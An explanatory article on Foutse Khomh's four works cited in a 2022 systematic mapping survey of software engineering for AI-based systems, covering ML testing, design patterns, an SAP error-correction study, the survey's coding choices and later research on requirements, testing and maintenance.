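# Foutse Khomh's work in "Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems: A Survey"

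## Who wrote the survey, and how does Foutse Khomh come into it?

Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, reviewed 248 studies of how engineers build, test, operate and maintain software that contains artificial intelligence. Foutse Khomh, a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, is not one of the survey's eight authors, but it cites four works he co-wrote, including one of the 248 studies.

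### Authors and publication

The authors worked at three institutions at the time. Silverio Martínez-Fernández, Xavier Franch and Marc Oriol were at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, and Justus Bogner and Stefan Wagner were at the University of Stuttgart. Julien Siebert, Adam Trendowicz and Anna Maria Vollmer were at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern. According to the journal version, two Spanish sources, the "Beatriz Galindo" programme and the DOGO4ML research project, paid for part of the work.

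Martínez-Fernández posted the first version, *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, on 5 May 2021 on arXiv, where researchers share papers before or alongside peer review. A revised version followed on 2 September. The journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM) published the 59-page article on 1 April 2022, in volume 31, issue 2. The journal abstract is nearly identical to that of the first preprint, with the same number of studies, period covered and main findings.

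The studies date from January 2010 to March 2020, so even the newest was two years old when the journal version appeared. That gap matters because the field was still changing. More than two thirds of the studies had come out since 2018, and almost all products built on large language models came after the cut-off.

### The survey's terms, with a car as the example

A car might have a camera and a program that looks for pedestrians in each image. When the program finds one in the car's path, other software decides whether to brake. The pedestrian detector is an *AI component*, a part of a software system that uses AI. The car's software as a whole is an *AI-based system* because it has at least one AI component.

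One AI component is enough to make a system AI-based. The brake controller, the dashboard and the event log may all be ordinary hand-written code, but they still belong to an AI-based system because they have to handle the detector's errors. The definition doesn't require machine learning either, so a route planner that follows hand-written search rules would also qualify, at least under broader definitions of AI.

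The survey is about *software engineering for AI* (SE4AI), the methods for building, testing, operating and maintaining AI-based systems. For the car, these would include a procedure for choosing training images, a way of testing the detector in fog, and a monitor that tracks its performance after the sale. In AI for software engineering, by contrast, engineers use AI as a tool for their own work, as when a coding assistant drafts the brake controller. A car with no AI component is an ordinary software system, even if its engineers used AI to build it.

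Some research does both at once, using AI to do software engineering for AI systems (SE4AI). One example is RepGen, a tool listed among Khomh's recent publications in *Foutse Khomh*, his profile at Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he is an associate member. RepGen uses a language model to write scripts that reproduce bugs in deep-learning software. It reproduced 85 of 106 real bugs.

The border between software engineering and AI research is less obvious. *Scoping Software Engineering for AI* (2024), an editorial in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, partly clarifies it: when a machine-learning model is one component of a larger software system, engineering that component may count as a core interest of software engineering. The editorial's examples are testing, verifying, repairing, understanding and optimising such components. A new way to test a neural network that spots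 pedestrians would fit easily, but a new network design that only improves accuracy is harder to place, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to include it.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues counted only *primary studies*, which report original research. In one, a team might alter a thousand street images and record how often a detector fails on them. A *secondary study* reviews other papers, for example fifty such experiments. The survey discusses earlier secondary studies as related work but leaves them out of the count, which avoids counting the same research twice. This rule also explains most of the differences in how the survey uses Khomh's four works. One is a primary study and is counted. Two are reviews, which the rule excludes whatever their quality. The fourth supports a statement in the introduction.

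The survey is a secondary study of a kind called a *systematic mapping study*. Its authors collect papers by a fixed procedure, so that others can check or repeat the search, and sort them into categories to show which topics have many papers and which have few. Such a study can show that many people have studied how to test detectors and few have studied how to maintain them. It can't show which testing method works best, or settle a narrow question as some other reviews try to do, such as whether adding night-time images to the training set reduces misses after dark. Nor does a lack of papers on a topic mean that practitioners are failing at it.

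For many of its categories the survey borrows from SWEBOK, the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, in which the IEEE Computer Society describes what a software engineer should know. The edition in force when the authors did their work dates from 2014 and has fifteen knowledge areas. Several of them translate directly to the car:

- Requirements: how many pedestrians may the detector miss, at what distance and in what weather?
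- Testing: how does the maker find out whether it meets that limit?
- Configuration management: which images and which training settings produced the version now on the road?
- Maintenance: what happens when electric scooters become common and the detector has never seen one?

Using an established scheme makes it possible to compare research on AI-based systems with the rest of software engineering. But the 2014 guide has no knowledge area for collecting and labelling training data, although data-related issues were the challenge that the survey's authors encountered most often.

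### Why behaviour learned from data upsets ordinary practice

In conventional software, an engineer writes a rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance." A colleague can read that rule, compare it with the requirement, and test it just above and just below the threshold.

Engineers train a program to recognise pedestrians instead of writing such a rule by hand. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the program's output agrees closely enough with the marks. The resulting rule is spread across those parameters, and an engineer learns very little from reading them. The survey's introduction cites a 2018 article by Khomh and others on the point that the system infers its behaviour from data.

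The first problem is writing the requirements. "Detect pedestrians" leaves unclear how to treat a person half hidden by a parked van, a child in a costume or a life-size figure on a poster, and no team can list all such cases in advance. In practice, the training images and a target error rate serve as part of the specification, so a gap in the images is also a gap in the requirements, one that no document shows.

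Testing also changes, because the target is now statistical. Suppose the maker wants evidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent test images without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that chance falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000. So the detector must find the pedestrians in all of roughly 30,000 varied images. Even this is optimistic, because images from the same drive are not independent, and a test set from sunny streets doesn't measure performance in snow.

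Then the team retrains the detector to fix a weakness with cyclists. An engineer who changes one line of conventional code can often work out which other parts the change can affect. Retraining, however, may shift any of the parameters, and the new version can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Strictly, the evidence from the 30,000 images applied only to the old version, so the maker has to run the test again. If engineers have used those images to guide their fixes, they need new ones for the test.

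Finding the cause of a failure is also harder. When a system misses a pedestrian, the cause may be the code, a wrong label, an unusual training setting, an outdated library or the chip that runs the model. In a recent publication listed on his Mila profile, Khomh and two colleagues collected 770 real bugs from 105 AI software projects in a dataset called AIFaultBench and tried to reproduce each one under recorded conditions. They reproduced 652, which is a good rate, but they could not reproduce the other 118 even as specialists documenting every step. Few development teams have that kind of time.

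The detector can also get worse even if its parameters stay the same, because clothing, vehicles and street layouts change, and the training images resemble the road a little less each year.

The extent of the break with older practice is debatable. Conventional programs also have vague requirements and bugs that nobody can reproduce, and manufacturers have accepted parts on statistical evidence for about a century. Most of the individual difficulties seem familiar, but their combination in one component seems new. Such a component has no readable rule, engineers can judge it only by sampling, and every revision puts the earlier evidence in doubt.

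### Khomh's field and posts

Khomh has built much of his career on this problem. He studied mathematics and then software engineering in Yaoundé, Cameroon, completed a doctorate at the Université de Montréal in 2011 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Queen's University in Ontario, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *About Polytechnique Montreal*. His interests include the maintenance and evolution of conventional software as well as AI. At Polytechnique he leads SWAT, a research team that works on software analytics and cloud engineering.

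He holds three research chairs, all concerned with whether people can rely on software that learns. Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts* lists a Canada Research Chair for work on intelligent software that people can trust. A second chair, for machine-learning software in particular, comes from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs a national programme of AI chairs. Quebec's public research fund, the FRQ, and IVADO, a Montreal research consortium for AI, sponsor the third, which covers quality assurance for machine-learning applications. According to IVADO's *Foutse Khomh*, its purpose is to produce theories, methods and tools for developing, testing and implementing high-quality software that incorporates machine learning, throughout the product's life.

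IVADO's description is close to a definition of SE4AI, though it is narrower than the survey's subject because it concerns only machine learning. It defines quality more broadly, including equity because bias in a learned system can put vulnerable groups at a disadvantage. By that standard, a pedestrian detector that missed wheelchair users more often than people on foot would be defective even if its average error rate were very low.

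Khomh also started a symposium at Polytechnique on software engineering for machine-learning applications and co-founded a Canadian training programme with SE4AI in its name. These efforts have much the same aim as the survey, which is written partly for educators in the hope of narrowing the gap between software engineering and AI in university courses.

His posts have changed recently, and some online profiles are out of date. In January 2026 he began a four-year term as Polytechnique's Director of Research and Innovation, according to Mila's *Professor Foutse Khomh Appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal*. Polytechnique's leadership page gives the title as Vice-President, Office of Research and Innovation. He remains a full professor. He had also been scientific co-director of IVADO since 2023. Polytechnique's directory still lists him in that role, but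 IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026) names Pal as his successor from March 2026.

The directory also lists Khomh as a senior associate editor of TOSEM, the journal that published the survey. The entry gives no starting date, so it does not show whether he was an editor there when the survey was under review.

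## What do Khomh's four works say, and how does the survey use them?

The earliest of the four works is *Software Engineering for Machine-Learning Applications*, a four-page article that Khomh, Adams and colleagues published in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 2018. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite it only once, in the survey's introduction, for the point that an AI-based system infers its behaviour from data. This is the first of four differences that they give as reasons for studying SE4AI. The others are mixed teams of data scientists and software engineers, different quality attributes, and datasets that keep changing.

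*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018), a much longer work, opens with the same point, describing conventional development as deductive and machine learning as inductive. It reviews how to test a program that has no complete specification.

### Faults in learned software, and tests for them

Ben Braiek and Khomh trace faults to two sources, the data and the model, and in each they separate mistakes of conception from mistakes of implementation. The pedestrian detector could have all four:

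- Data, conception: the training set contains duplicates, extreme outliers or useless features.
- Data, implementation: the code that shuffles the images attaches labels to the wrong ones.
- Model, conception: the training images don't represent the streets where the car will drive.
- Model, implementation: a programmer copies the code for one layer of the network and forgets to change the parameters, so two layers share them.

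The copying mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because the network still trains and gives answers. With *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model, the review counts *n* × *m* possible fault locations. That product is actually the number of pairs of faults, not locations, but an engineer who sees a bad prediction does have to search both the data and the model.

The tests fall into three groups, depending on whether the tester examines the data, the model or the program that trains the model. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues cite the 2020 journal version and report that, of its 37 studies, five concern data, 19 concern models and 13 concern the training program.

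Data tests are the closest to ordinary quality control. The simplest compare each feature's average, range and frequencies with what the engineers expect. Cleaning a very large dataset completely is impractical, so the tool ActiveClean picks batches of records that are probably dirty, lets a developer fix them, updates the model and repeats. Another tool, BoostClean, also chooses the repairs. On eight datasets with real errors, it raised accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points over the best simpler alternatives, but it has to train several models to do so.

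A tester who treats the model as a black box alters an input slightly and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. White-box tests also use the network's internals. DeepXplore, an early white-box tool, gives the same altered image to several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a probable error. It searches for images that cause disagreements and also activate as many neurons as possible, much as a conventional tester tries to run as many lines of code as possible. DeepTest needs only one driving network. It adds rain, fog or blur to a road image and compares the outputs before and after. If light rain changes the steering sharply, something is wrong, and testers can detect this without labeling the image. This is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether two outputs relate as they should when the correct output is unknown.

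The training program poses the same difficulty in a worse form. Nobody knows in advance what the parameters should be, so a programmer has no correct result for comparison. But parts of the computation have known properties. During training the program repeatedly computes a gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and a mistake in that formula can spoil the training without stopping it. The programmer can estimate the slope separately by moving a parameter *x* a small distance *h* in both directions:

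f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to *h*², or only to *h* if the programmer moves the parameter in just one direction. If the estimate and the program's own gradient differ by more than a small fraction, the code is probably wrong. Two further checks are even simpler. An untrained classifier with *N* classes should start with a loss (its measure of error) of about −log(1/*N*), or 2.3 for ten classes, because it gives each class about the same probability. A working network should also be able to memorise a handful of examples perfectly.

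The 2018 version doesn't collect the gaps in one list. They appear as limits of the individual techniques:

- Black-box tests mostly use changes too small for a person to notice, because after a visible change someone has to check that the label is still right. They therefore miss much of what a model meets in use.
- One method that tests combinations of neurons relies on a mathematical solver that may not cope with large networks.
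- A formal proof can show that the mathematics of a training program is correct, but it doesn't cover the rounding errors of a real computer.
- Neuron coverage can reach almost 100 per cent with very little testing. Sun and others got there with 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits, while the tests still missed many kinds of wrong behaviour.

The coverage result seems the most serious, because a team could easily take a high coverage figure as a reason to stop testing.

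The survey describes Ben Braiek and Khomh's review in a few lines under related work and in one row of a table of earlier reviews. The row lists 18 challenges from the review, in six groups. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues use the table to support their claim that no earlier review was as broad and deep as theirs. They exclude secondary studies, so the review is not among their 248 studies, but several of the studies it discusses are, including DeepTest and the study of neuron combinations. The exclusion therefore omits little of the original research, but it does omit the reviewers' judgement of that research. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues count 20 papers on testing metrics, 14 of them about coverage, without mentioning the doubts about coverage that Ben Braiek and Khomh had already set out, so their map of the field doesn't show whether a measure with many papers is weak or strong.

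### Thirty-three patterns, from 35 sources or 38

In the second review, *Studying Software Engineering Patterns for Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Washizaki, Uchida, Khomh and Yann-Gaël Guéhéneuc collected *design patterns* (reusable solutions to recurring problems) and *anti-patterns* (common solutions that cause trouble).

The survey gives the number of sources as 35 in the text and 38 in the table. The original explains both figures. The team kept 10 of the 23 scholarly papers from their database search and 25 of 48 documents from Google, mostly "grey literature" such as company blogs, slides and online guides, for a total of 35. They then followed up references ("snowballing"), which produced nine more papers, and kept three of them, bringing the full number to 38.

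The team extracted 69 patterns from these documents and kept the 33 about software architecture or design. One pattern separates business logic from the machine-learning model. In a shop's system, the rule that nobody may return goods after 30 days would sit in one layer and the model that flags suspicious returns in another, with a defined interface between them. If the system refuses a valid return, a developer can then tell which part failed. An anti-pattern, the "pipeline jungle", is data preparation that has grown piece by piece until every change requires a laborious test of the whole chain.

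Washizaki and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their evidence is limited. Twelve of the 33 patterns come from one 2015 paper by Sculley and others on hidden technical debt. The team also sent a questionnaire to more than 760 developers in Japan and received nine replies. Seven said they worked out requirements ad hoc, and none used patterns for it. They conclude that developers need patterns made for machine learning, which may be true, but nine replies are too few to show it.

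The survey's summary also omits a qualification when it reports that few or no patterns exist for many phases of machine-learning work. In the original classification, the columns for collecting, cleaning and labelling data and for preparing features are empty, while the column for deployment lists many patterns. But Washizaki and colleagues attribute this to their decision to keep only architecture and design patterns, which mostly affect the later stages. The empty columns are therefore weak evidence that nobody had written down good practice for handling data.

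Later authors have used the review as a starting point. In *A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems*, Emanuilov and Dimov (2025) cite it for the need to collect such patterns systematically, then turn to a 2023 review of design patterns for AI-based systems by Heiland, Hauser and Bogner. Bogner also worked on the survey.

One of the 33 patterns, dividing machine-learning components into separate modules, comes from the fourth of Khomh's works. The survey thus covers that study both directly and through its discussion of a review that draws on it.

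### The SAP study

*Machine Learning Software Engineering in Practice* (Rahman, Rivera and colleagues, 2019) describes a joint project of Polytechnique Montréal and the business software company SAP. Khomh and Guéhéneuc took part for Polytechnique. SAP's retail customers record millions of sales, and some records contain errors. SAP's software runs a series of checks on each transaction a till sends in. If a check fails, an employee of the retailer has to find the mistake and correct it by hand, which is slow and can introduce new errors. The team wanted to use machine learning to find the errors and propose corrections.

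The team needed examples of wrong transactions together with their corrections to train a model. SAP's main table keeps only the latest version of each transaction, so every correction had overwritten the error. But a second table logs each change with the field's name, its old value and its new one. The team used this log to undo the corrections and rebuild the faulty versions. They left out transactions with more than 20 items and added some that had never contained an error.

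The first of their two models is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees to identify which fields in a transaction are wrong. It can flag several errors in one transaction. The second model uses logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to rank the possible correct values for a wrong field. The team also tried neural networks for both tasks but got worse results, probably because most types of error had at most a few hundred corrected examples.

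The published results cover one type of field, the tender type code, which records how the customer paid. The detector was right more than 90 per cent of the time for the first such code in a transaction, but did worse on the second and third codes, which had fewer examples. The second model's first suggestion was the right correction in 76 per cent of cases, and its top five included the right correction in 93 per cent. An error rate of about one in four makes the first suggestion a poor basis for unattended correction, but a short list that usually contains the right value could still save a clerk some time. Rahman and colleagues tested the models as a web service but give no figures for time or money saved, although cost was a main reason for the project.

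Much of the rest of the paper is about 20 challenges: six in software engineering, from requirements to deployment; nine in machine learning, from formulating the problem to ethics; and five in collaboration between a university and a company. The evidence for these challenges varies.

Requirements can change often, and in this project the researchers also got them second-hand. They had no direct contact with the retailers' staff and learned from SAP how people corrected errors. They think watching the work on site would have been faster, and they warn that discovering a requirement late can be expensive.

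An ordinary unit test compares a program's output with the one value the programmer expects. The team had no such value to test against, because a learned model's output depends on its data, features and settings. A model can also give reasonable results despite a bug. The team measured accuracy on data kept out of training, ran unit tests on individual modules and then tested the whole system.

The third challenge is that a model can get worse as the data change, for example when a retailer starts to accept a new payment method. The authors recommend monitoring the data and the model, keeping versions of both, and retraining when necessary. This is sensible advice, but they don't describe any of their own models getting worse in this way. The project lasted six rounds of 30 days, which may have been too short for them to see it happen.

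The five collaboration challenges are the least well supported. The authors rely on earlier literature and general remarks, such as that academics care more about findings and companies more about business value, and they describe no incident from the project. They also do not discuss threats to the validity of their results, an omission the survey found in about three quarters of its case studies.

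### What the survey's coding did with the 20 challenges

The SAP study probably entered the survey through snowballing. The survey cites it as an arXiv preprint, and the authors note that searches of databases such as Scopus, which supplied their first set of papers, don't find such preprints.

Martínez-Fernández and colleagues then filed Rahman and colleagues' paper under software construction, the SWEBOK area for writing and assembling code. They list it among eight studies of "practices and guidelines" and describe it in a few words about detecting and correcting transaction errors at SAP. That fits the half of the paper about the two models. But Rahman and colleagues name the challenges first among their contributions, and the survey puts seven other construction studies in a separate subcategory for challenges.

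To answer its research question about challenges, the survey used only the studies labelled "challenges" in at least one area. These were 39 of the 248 studies, and the survey extracted 94 challenges from them. The SAP study isn't in the table of papers that supplied these challenges, so none of its 20 challenges is among the 94.

The labeling scheme did not require this result, since a study could have several labels. For example, a survey of deep-learning practitioners by Zhang and others appears under both practices and challenges of construction. For nearly every paper, one researcher extracted the data and small groups then assigned the labels. The authors acknowledge that some of these decisions were open to interpretation.

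The table names only 27 different papers, so the SAP study is one of about a dozen of the 39 that are missing. Another is *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper by Arpteg and others, which the survey had labelled as a study of challenges. The most likely reason for the gaps is that the survey's authors removed challenges that repeated another paper's or were too general to analyse. They might have removed several of the SAP study's challenges as too general, since "understand the problem" is advice for almost any project.

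The 94 are therefore a selection of the challenges in the 248 studies. Adding SAP's list would probably not change the survey's main finding about them, because several of SAP's machine-learning challenges concern data, which the survey already ranks as the most frequent source of trouble. The survey's observation that the challenges are mainly technical seems a little less certain, because a quarter of SAP's challenges are about people from two organisations working together, and the survey left these out.

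The same coding affects the survey's count for software maintenance, an area that its authors describe as neglected. The survey names all six studies it places in that area, and the SAP study isn't one of them, even though it discusses monitoring, retraining and version control. The six are the studies that the coders saw as being about maintenance, so papers that cover it among many other topics may not be counted. The gap is probably still real, since it would take a great many such papers to bring maintenance close to the 115 studies of testing.

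### How many of the 248 studies are Khomh's?

At least one of the 248 studies counted in the survey is by Khomh. The reference list has 233 entries, including four with Khomh as an author, but it covers only works that the text cites. At least 40 of the entries are standards, guides to method, earlier reviews and other background, so the article doesn't name more than 50 of the counted studies, and some of those could be his.

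The 2018 magazine article might also be among the 248. At four pages, it is long enough to meet the survey's rule excluding papers of two pages or less, but the survey also excludes editorials and conference summaries, and its results never refer to the article. The authors deposited their full selection and coding files in the online repository figshare. From the survey's text alone, only the SAP study is certain to be among the 248, so at least one of Khomh's works is included.

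## How has the survey been used since, and do its gaps remain?

In June 2026, Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for most academic articles, listed 249 works citing the survey. In July, the search site Paperguide showed 285 citations, but it doesn't name the index it uses for that count.

The totals probably differ mainly because the services count different citations, and less because of the month between them. Crossref matches the reference lists that publishers send it, so it misses citations in papers whose publishers send none. Scopus covers a selected set of journals and conferences. OpenAlex combines Crossref's data with other sources. Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar also collect papers from the open web, including preprints, and Google Scholar usually gives the highest totals because it counts theses and reports too. An index may also combine citations of the 2021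 preprint and the 2022 article or count them separately. Paperguide dates the survey to 2021, which suggests its total includes citations of the preprint.

Either figure shows that researchers cite the survey regularly, but not that they agree with it or have checked its findings. The citations are credited to the survey's eight authors, and citing the survey isn't the same as citing any of Khomh's four works, so the count doesn't measure his influence.

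### What citing papers take from it

Some papers use only the survey's definition of AI-based systems, and they tend to change it slightly. Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, cite the survey when they describe AI-based software as systems in which AI components are integral to what the software does. The survey's definition requires only one AI component, so a car whose only AI is voice control for the radio would meet it but arguably not theirs.

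Assres, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *State-of-the-Art and Challenges of Engineering ML-Enabled Software Systems*, credit the survey for their definition but replace "AI" with "ML" (machine learning). Their version excludes, for example, a route planner that follows hand-written search rules. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture Decisions in AI-based Systems Development*, use almost exactly the survey's wording. These differences matter little within a single paper, but anyone comparing results across the papers is comparing slightly different sets of systems.

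Other papers use the survey as an overview of the field. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, cite its 248 studies as broader context before turning to their own, much narrower subject. Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*, mention the survey only in passing. They study how software engineering researchers use machine learning in their own work, and they cite the survey as an example of research in the opposite direction.

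Assres and colleagues also repeat one of the gaps the survey identified, which is that few studies described the requirements process as a whole. They add that 60 per cent of the survey's "selected studies" concentrated on non-functional requirements, which concern how fast, safe or fair a system should be. That percentage almost certainly applies only to the studies of requirements, but a reader of the later review could easily take it to describe the whole field. If it did apply to all 248 studies, about 149 would have concentrated on non-functional requirements, more than the 115 that the survey counts for testing.

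Khomh's later work doesn't always draw on the survey, even where the subjects overlap. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) does not cite the survey, although its 151 references include a paper on quality models co-written by Siebert and Trendowicz, who also co-wrote the survey. It cites Ben Braiek and Khomh's review for the sources of faults in machine-learning systems.

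### Requirements

Research on requirements for AI-based systems has grown. Cannavale and colleagues cite two later mapping studies of the area, one by Ahmad and others with 43 primary studies and one by Habiba and others with 126. The two may have searched differently, so research didn't necessarily triple between them. But 126 is about half the number of studies the survey found for all of SE4AI.

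It is harder to tell whether the work has become easier for practitioners. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides an early check. It covers 50 papers from 2010 to 2022, each based on interviews or surveys of practitioners across several projects. The 43 that gave numbers reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses in total, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. Nahar and colleagues extracted 520 passages about problems, sorted them by theme, and counted how many papers reported each theme.

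Seventeen of the 50 papers reported unrealistic expectations among customers, managers or colleagues who knew too little about AI. Some customers, for example, wanted a system with no false positives. Another common problem, also in 17 papers, was translating a business goal into a measure of model performance. Seven papers mentioned legal constraints, such as having to remove people's data from the training set after they withdraw consent.

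Poor data quality also appeared in 17 papers. This fits the survey's finding that data cause the most frequent challenges, but misunderstandings between people were reported just as widely, which weakens the survey's observation that the challenges are mainly technical. Zhang and colleagues found mainly technical difficulties in 174 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 128 issues from software projects on GitHub. But developers go to those sites with technical questions, and few would post there about a manager's unrealistic expectations. Interviews seem better suited to finding such problems.

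Nahar and colleagues' counts also have limits, because they show how many papers mention a problem, not how many practitioners have it. The studies covered different questions, so a paper may leave out a problem only because the researchers didn't ask about it.

The review by Assres and colleagues gives a more recent count. They selected 40 papers from databases and added 26 through snowballing. Their chart lists 15 works under requirements and 17 under design, so requirements don't look especially understudied in their review. One of the 15 is a paper by Rahman and others that appears to be the SAP study, which they cite for the point that a machine-learning component's requirements may change often. The survey had listed the SAP study only under construction, whereas Assres and colleagues list this paper under requirements, design, coding and deployment. The count for an area may therefore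 depend partly on how a review's authors sort papers.

Khomh seems to have contributed little to research on requirements. The SAP study discusses them as one challenge among many, and none of his later studies described below focuses mainly on them.

### Testing and quality

Testing has always had many papers, but it is unclear whether the research has helped. Of the 50 papers Nahar and colleagues collected, 19 reported difficulty testing and debugging models, more than reported any single problem with requirements or data. Practitioners struggled to decide which mistakes were acceptable and to find and label representative test data. Eight papers reported trouble testing the whole system, including how several models affect one another.

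Openja and colleagues studied what developers test in practice. They started with 29,972 software projects on GitHub, took the 500 with the most stars (users' marks of approval), and kept 138 that contained a machine-learning model and met conditions on tests, activity and releases. They then kept only projects whose tests were in Python or C/C++, which left 11. The drop from 138 to 11 is surprisingly steep, since most machine-learning software uses those languages. The paper's discussion of its limits also refers to nine projects instead of 11.

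The team classified a random sample of each project's test cases by hand. Apollo, a self-driving car platform with 28 machine-learning models, had the most source-code changes of any project. The team examined 207 of its 439 test cases.

One common technique was *oracle approximation*, in which a test accepts any result close enough to the expected one. Suppose a pedestrian detector should give an image a score of 0.800. Small rounding differences between computers might produce 0.8004, and a test that requires exact equality would fail even though there is no real fault. A test that compares the numbers to three decimal places would accept 0.8004 and still reject 0.803. The tolerance is hard to choose, because one that is too loose can hide a real fault.

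Other common tests checked whether a program handles errors properly or whether its results have the expected statistical properties. Openja and colleagues identified 15 testing strategies and 17 properties that developers test, such as correctness, efficiency and fairness. Developers used fewer than 40 per cent of the strategies consistently across several projects, and tested only 20 to 30 per cent of the properties in all of those projects. Fairness made up about 6 per cent of the testing in recommendation systems and 3.9 per cent in computer vision. Security and privacy made up 2 per cent in computer vision and less elsewhere.

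These results suggest a gap between the techniques researchers publish and the tests developers write. Eleven projects are too few to establish how wide it is. The selection also favours popular projects that already have several test files, so less visible projects may test even less. On the other hand, open-source test files would not show other kinds of testing, such as a company's road tests of a car.

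Khomh's group also designed a second study, based on interviews with practitioners. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), with Khomh as one of four authors, published the plan in *Quality issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* before conducting the interviews. Publishing a plan first makes it harder to change the questions to suit the answers. The group wanted a catalogue of real quality problems that could later help them build better quality assurance tools.

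The completed study, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), combines the interviews with a questionnaire to practitioners. It describes each problem and gives its causes, consequences and recommended remedies. Hamdani and colleagues include its later journal version among their primary studies, where they report 37 practitioners and list Khomh as the last of six authors. The study can show which problems occur and how people deal with them, but 37 practitioners are too few to establish how common each problem is across the industry.

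Hamdani and colleagues' review covers research on the quality of AI software from January 2020 to mid-January 2026. Their search returned 3,628 records, from which they kept 20 studies, and snowballing added 13 more. The total of 33 probably understates how much was published in that period, because the search required a paper to mention AI software, a quality term, and a word such as "metric" or "method" in its title, abstract or keywords.

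Of these 33 studies, 13 concern weaknesses in existing models of software quality. Several discuss ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 international standard of quality characteristics for AI systems. Critics say it lacks specific measures and thresholds. A standard might require a detector to be robust without specifying how many foggy images it must get right. Researchers have proposed additional measures, but much of this work is at an early stage. Hamdani and colleagues classify ten studies as investigations of practice, eight as proposals without full-scale validation, and only three as controlled evaluations. Two of the 33 offer a tool or checklist. More work on quality has evidently appeared since 2020, but much of it still needs testing in companies.

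### Maintenance

The survey placed only six studies in maintenance. By comparison, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on monitoring alone.

Naveed and colleagues list their review under "maintaining software", so it seems fair to compare it with the survey's six maintenance studies. But the increase from six to 136 doesn't measure how fast the field grew, because their review includes grey literature as well as research papers, some of the papers may predate March 2020, and studies of monitoring may be filed under quality or another heading in the survey. It is safer to conclude that there is now a substantial literature on detecting when a deployed model gets worse.

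The evidence looks thinner for the next stage, when engineers have to repair or replace the model. Assres and colleagues list just seven works under maintenance. Four are labelled "predictive maintenance", which usually means using AI to forecast when a machine will need repair, not maintaining the AI itself. Another is the survey by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues. If the label has its usual meaning, only the other two could be new evidence about maintaining AI-based systems.

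Monitoring was also a problem in practice. In 15 of the 50 papers Nahar and colleagues reviewed, teams thought about monitoring and future changes only late, often after launch. Some teams that did monitor their models relied on improvised logs and manual checks. In seven papers, practitioners had trouble keeping track of which data had produced which model. Without that record, engineers can't easily tell whether a drop in accuracy came from new data or from a change in the code. The most recent of these papers date from 2022, so better tools may have helped since.

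Researchers have also started to divide maintenance into narrower topics. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) treats version management, monitoring, readable code and modular design as essential to keeping a learned system maintainable. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2026) covers one form of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts cause when someone later has to change a system. It cites the interview study from Khomh's group.

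Khomh's own work relevant to maintenance is mostly about bugs and deployment. His group's bug dataset, AIFaultBench, and bug-reproduction tool, RepGen, address an early step in maintenance, because engineers who can't reproduce a failure will struggle to confirm that they have fixed it. In 2022 he also co-wrote studies of how machine-learning projects use Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run, and of the difficulties of converting deep-learning models between formats. This work helps engineers move and repair systems, but it doesn't show how well an AI-based system keeps working over years of retraining. Studying that would require records from the same system over a long period.

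### What a survey ending in March 2020 could not cover

The survey's studies date from when teams typically trained a model for one task and built it into a larger program. A team that builds on a large language model often uses one that another company trained. It may be unable to see the training data or retrain the model, and the provider may replace the model with a new version. Much of the earlier advice about selecting training images or recording the settings of each training run is then of little direct use, but testing after every change becomes more important.

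Generative AI agents add another difficulty. Cannavale and colleagues define these as software that combines a language model's reasoning with tools to pursue a goal for a user. An agent might look up a customer's order and then change it. It has some freedom to choose which tools to use and when, and the same request can lead to different results. An agent may both judge a situation and act on it, whereas the pedestrian detector leaves the braking to other software.

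The idea of designing software as agents is older than language models, and methods such as KAOS and Tropos already helped engineers write requirements for such software. In those methods, the engineer specifies the agent's goals and reasoning by hand, whereas the behaviour of the newer agents depends on a language model, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Cannavale and colleagues therefore treat the engineering problem as new.

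They interviewed 36 practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each about how teams decide what such an agent should do. They concluded that teams repeatedly scope the need, build the agent, observe what it does, and revise what they ask for. Suppose a shop first asks for an agent that resolves complaints quickly. During a trial, the agent refunds an expensive purchase without checking that the customer has returned it. Nobody had thought to rule this out, so the team makes the requirement more precise by adding a rule about refunds and a test case that checks it.

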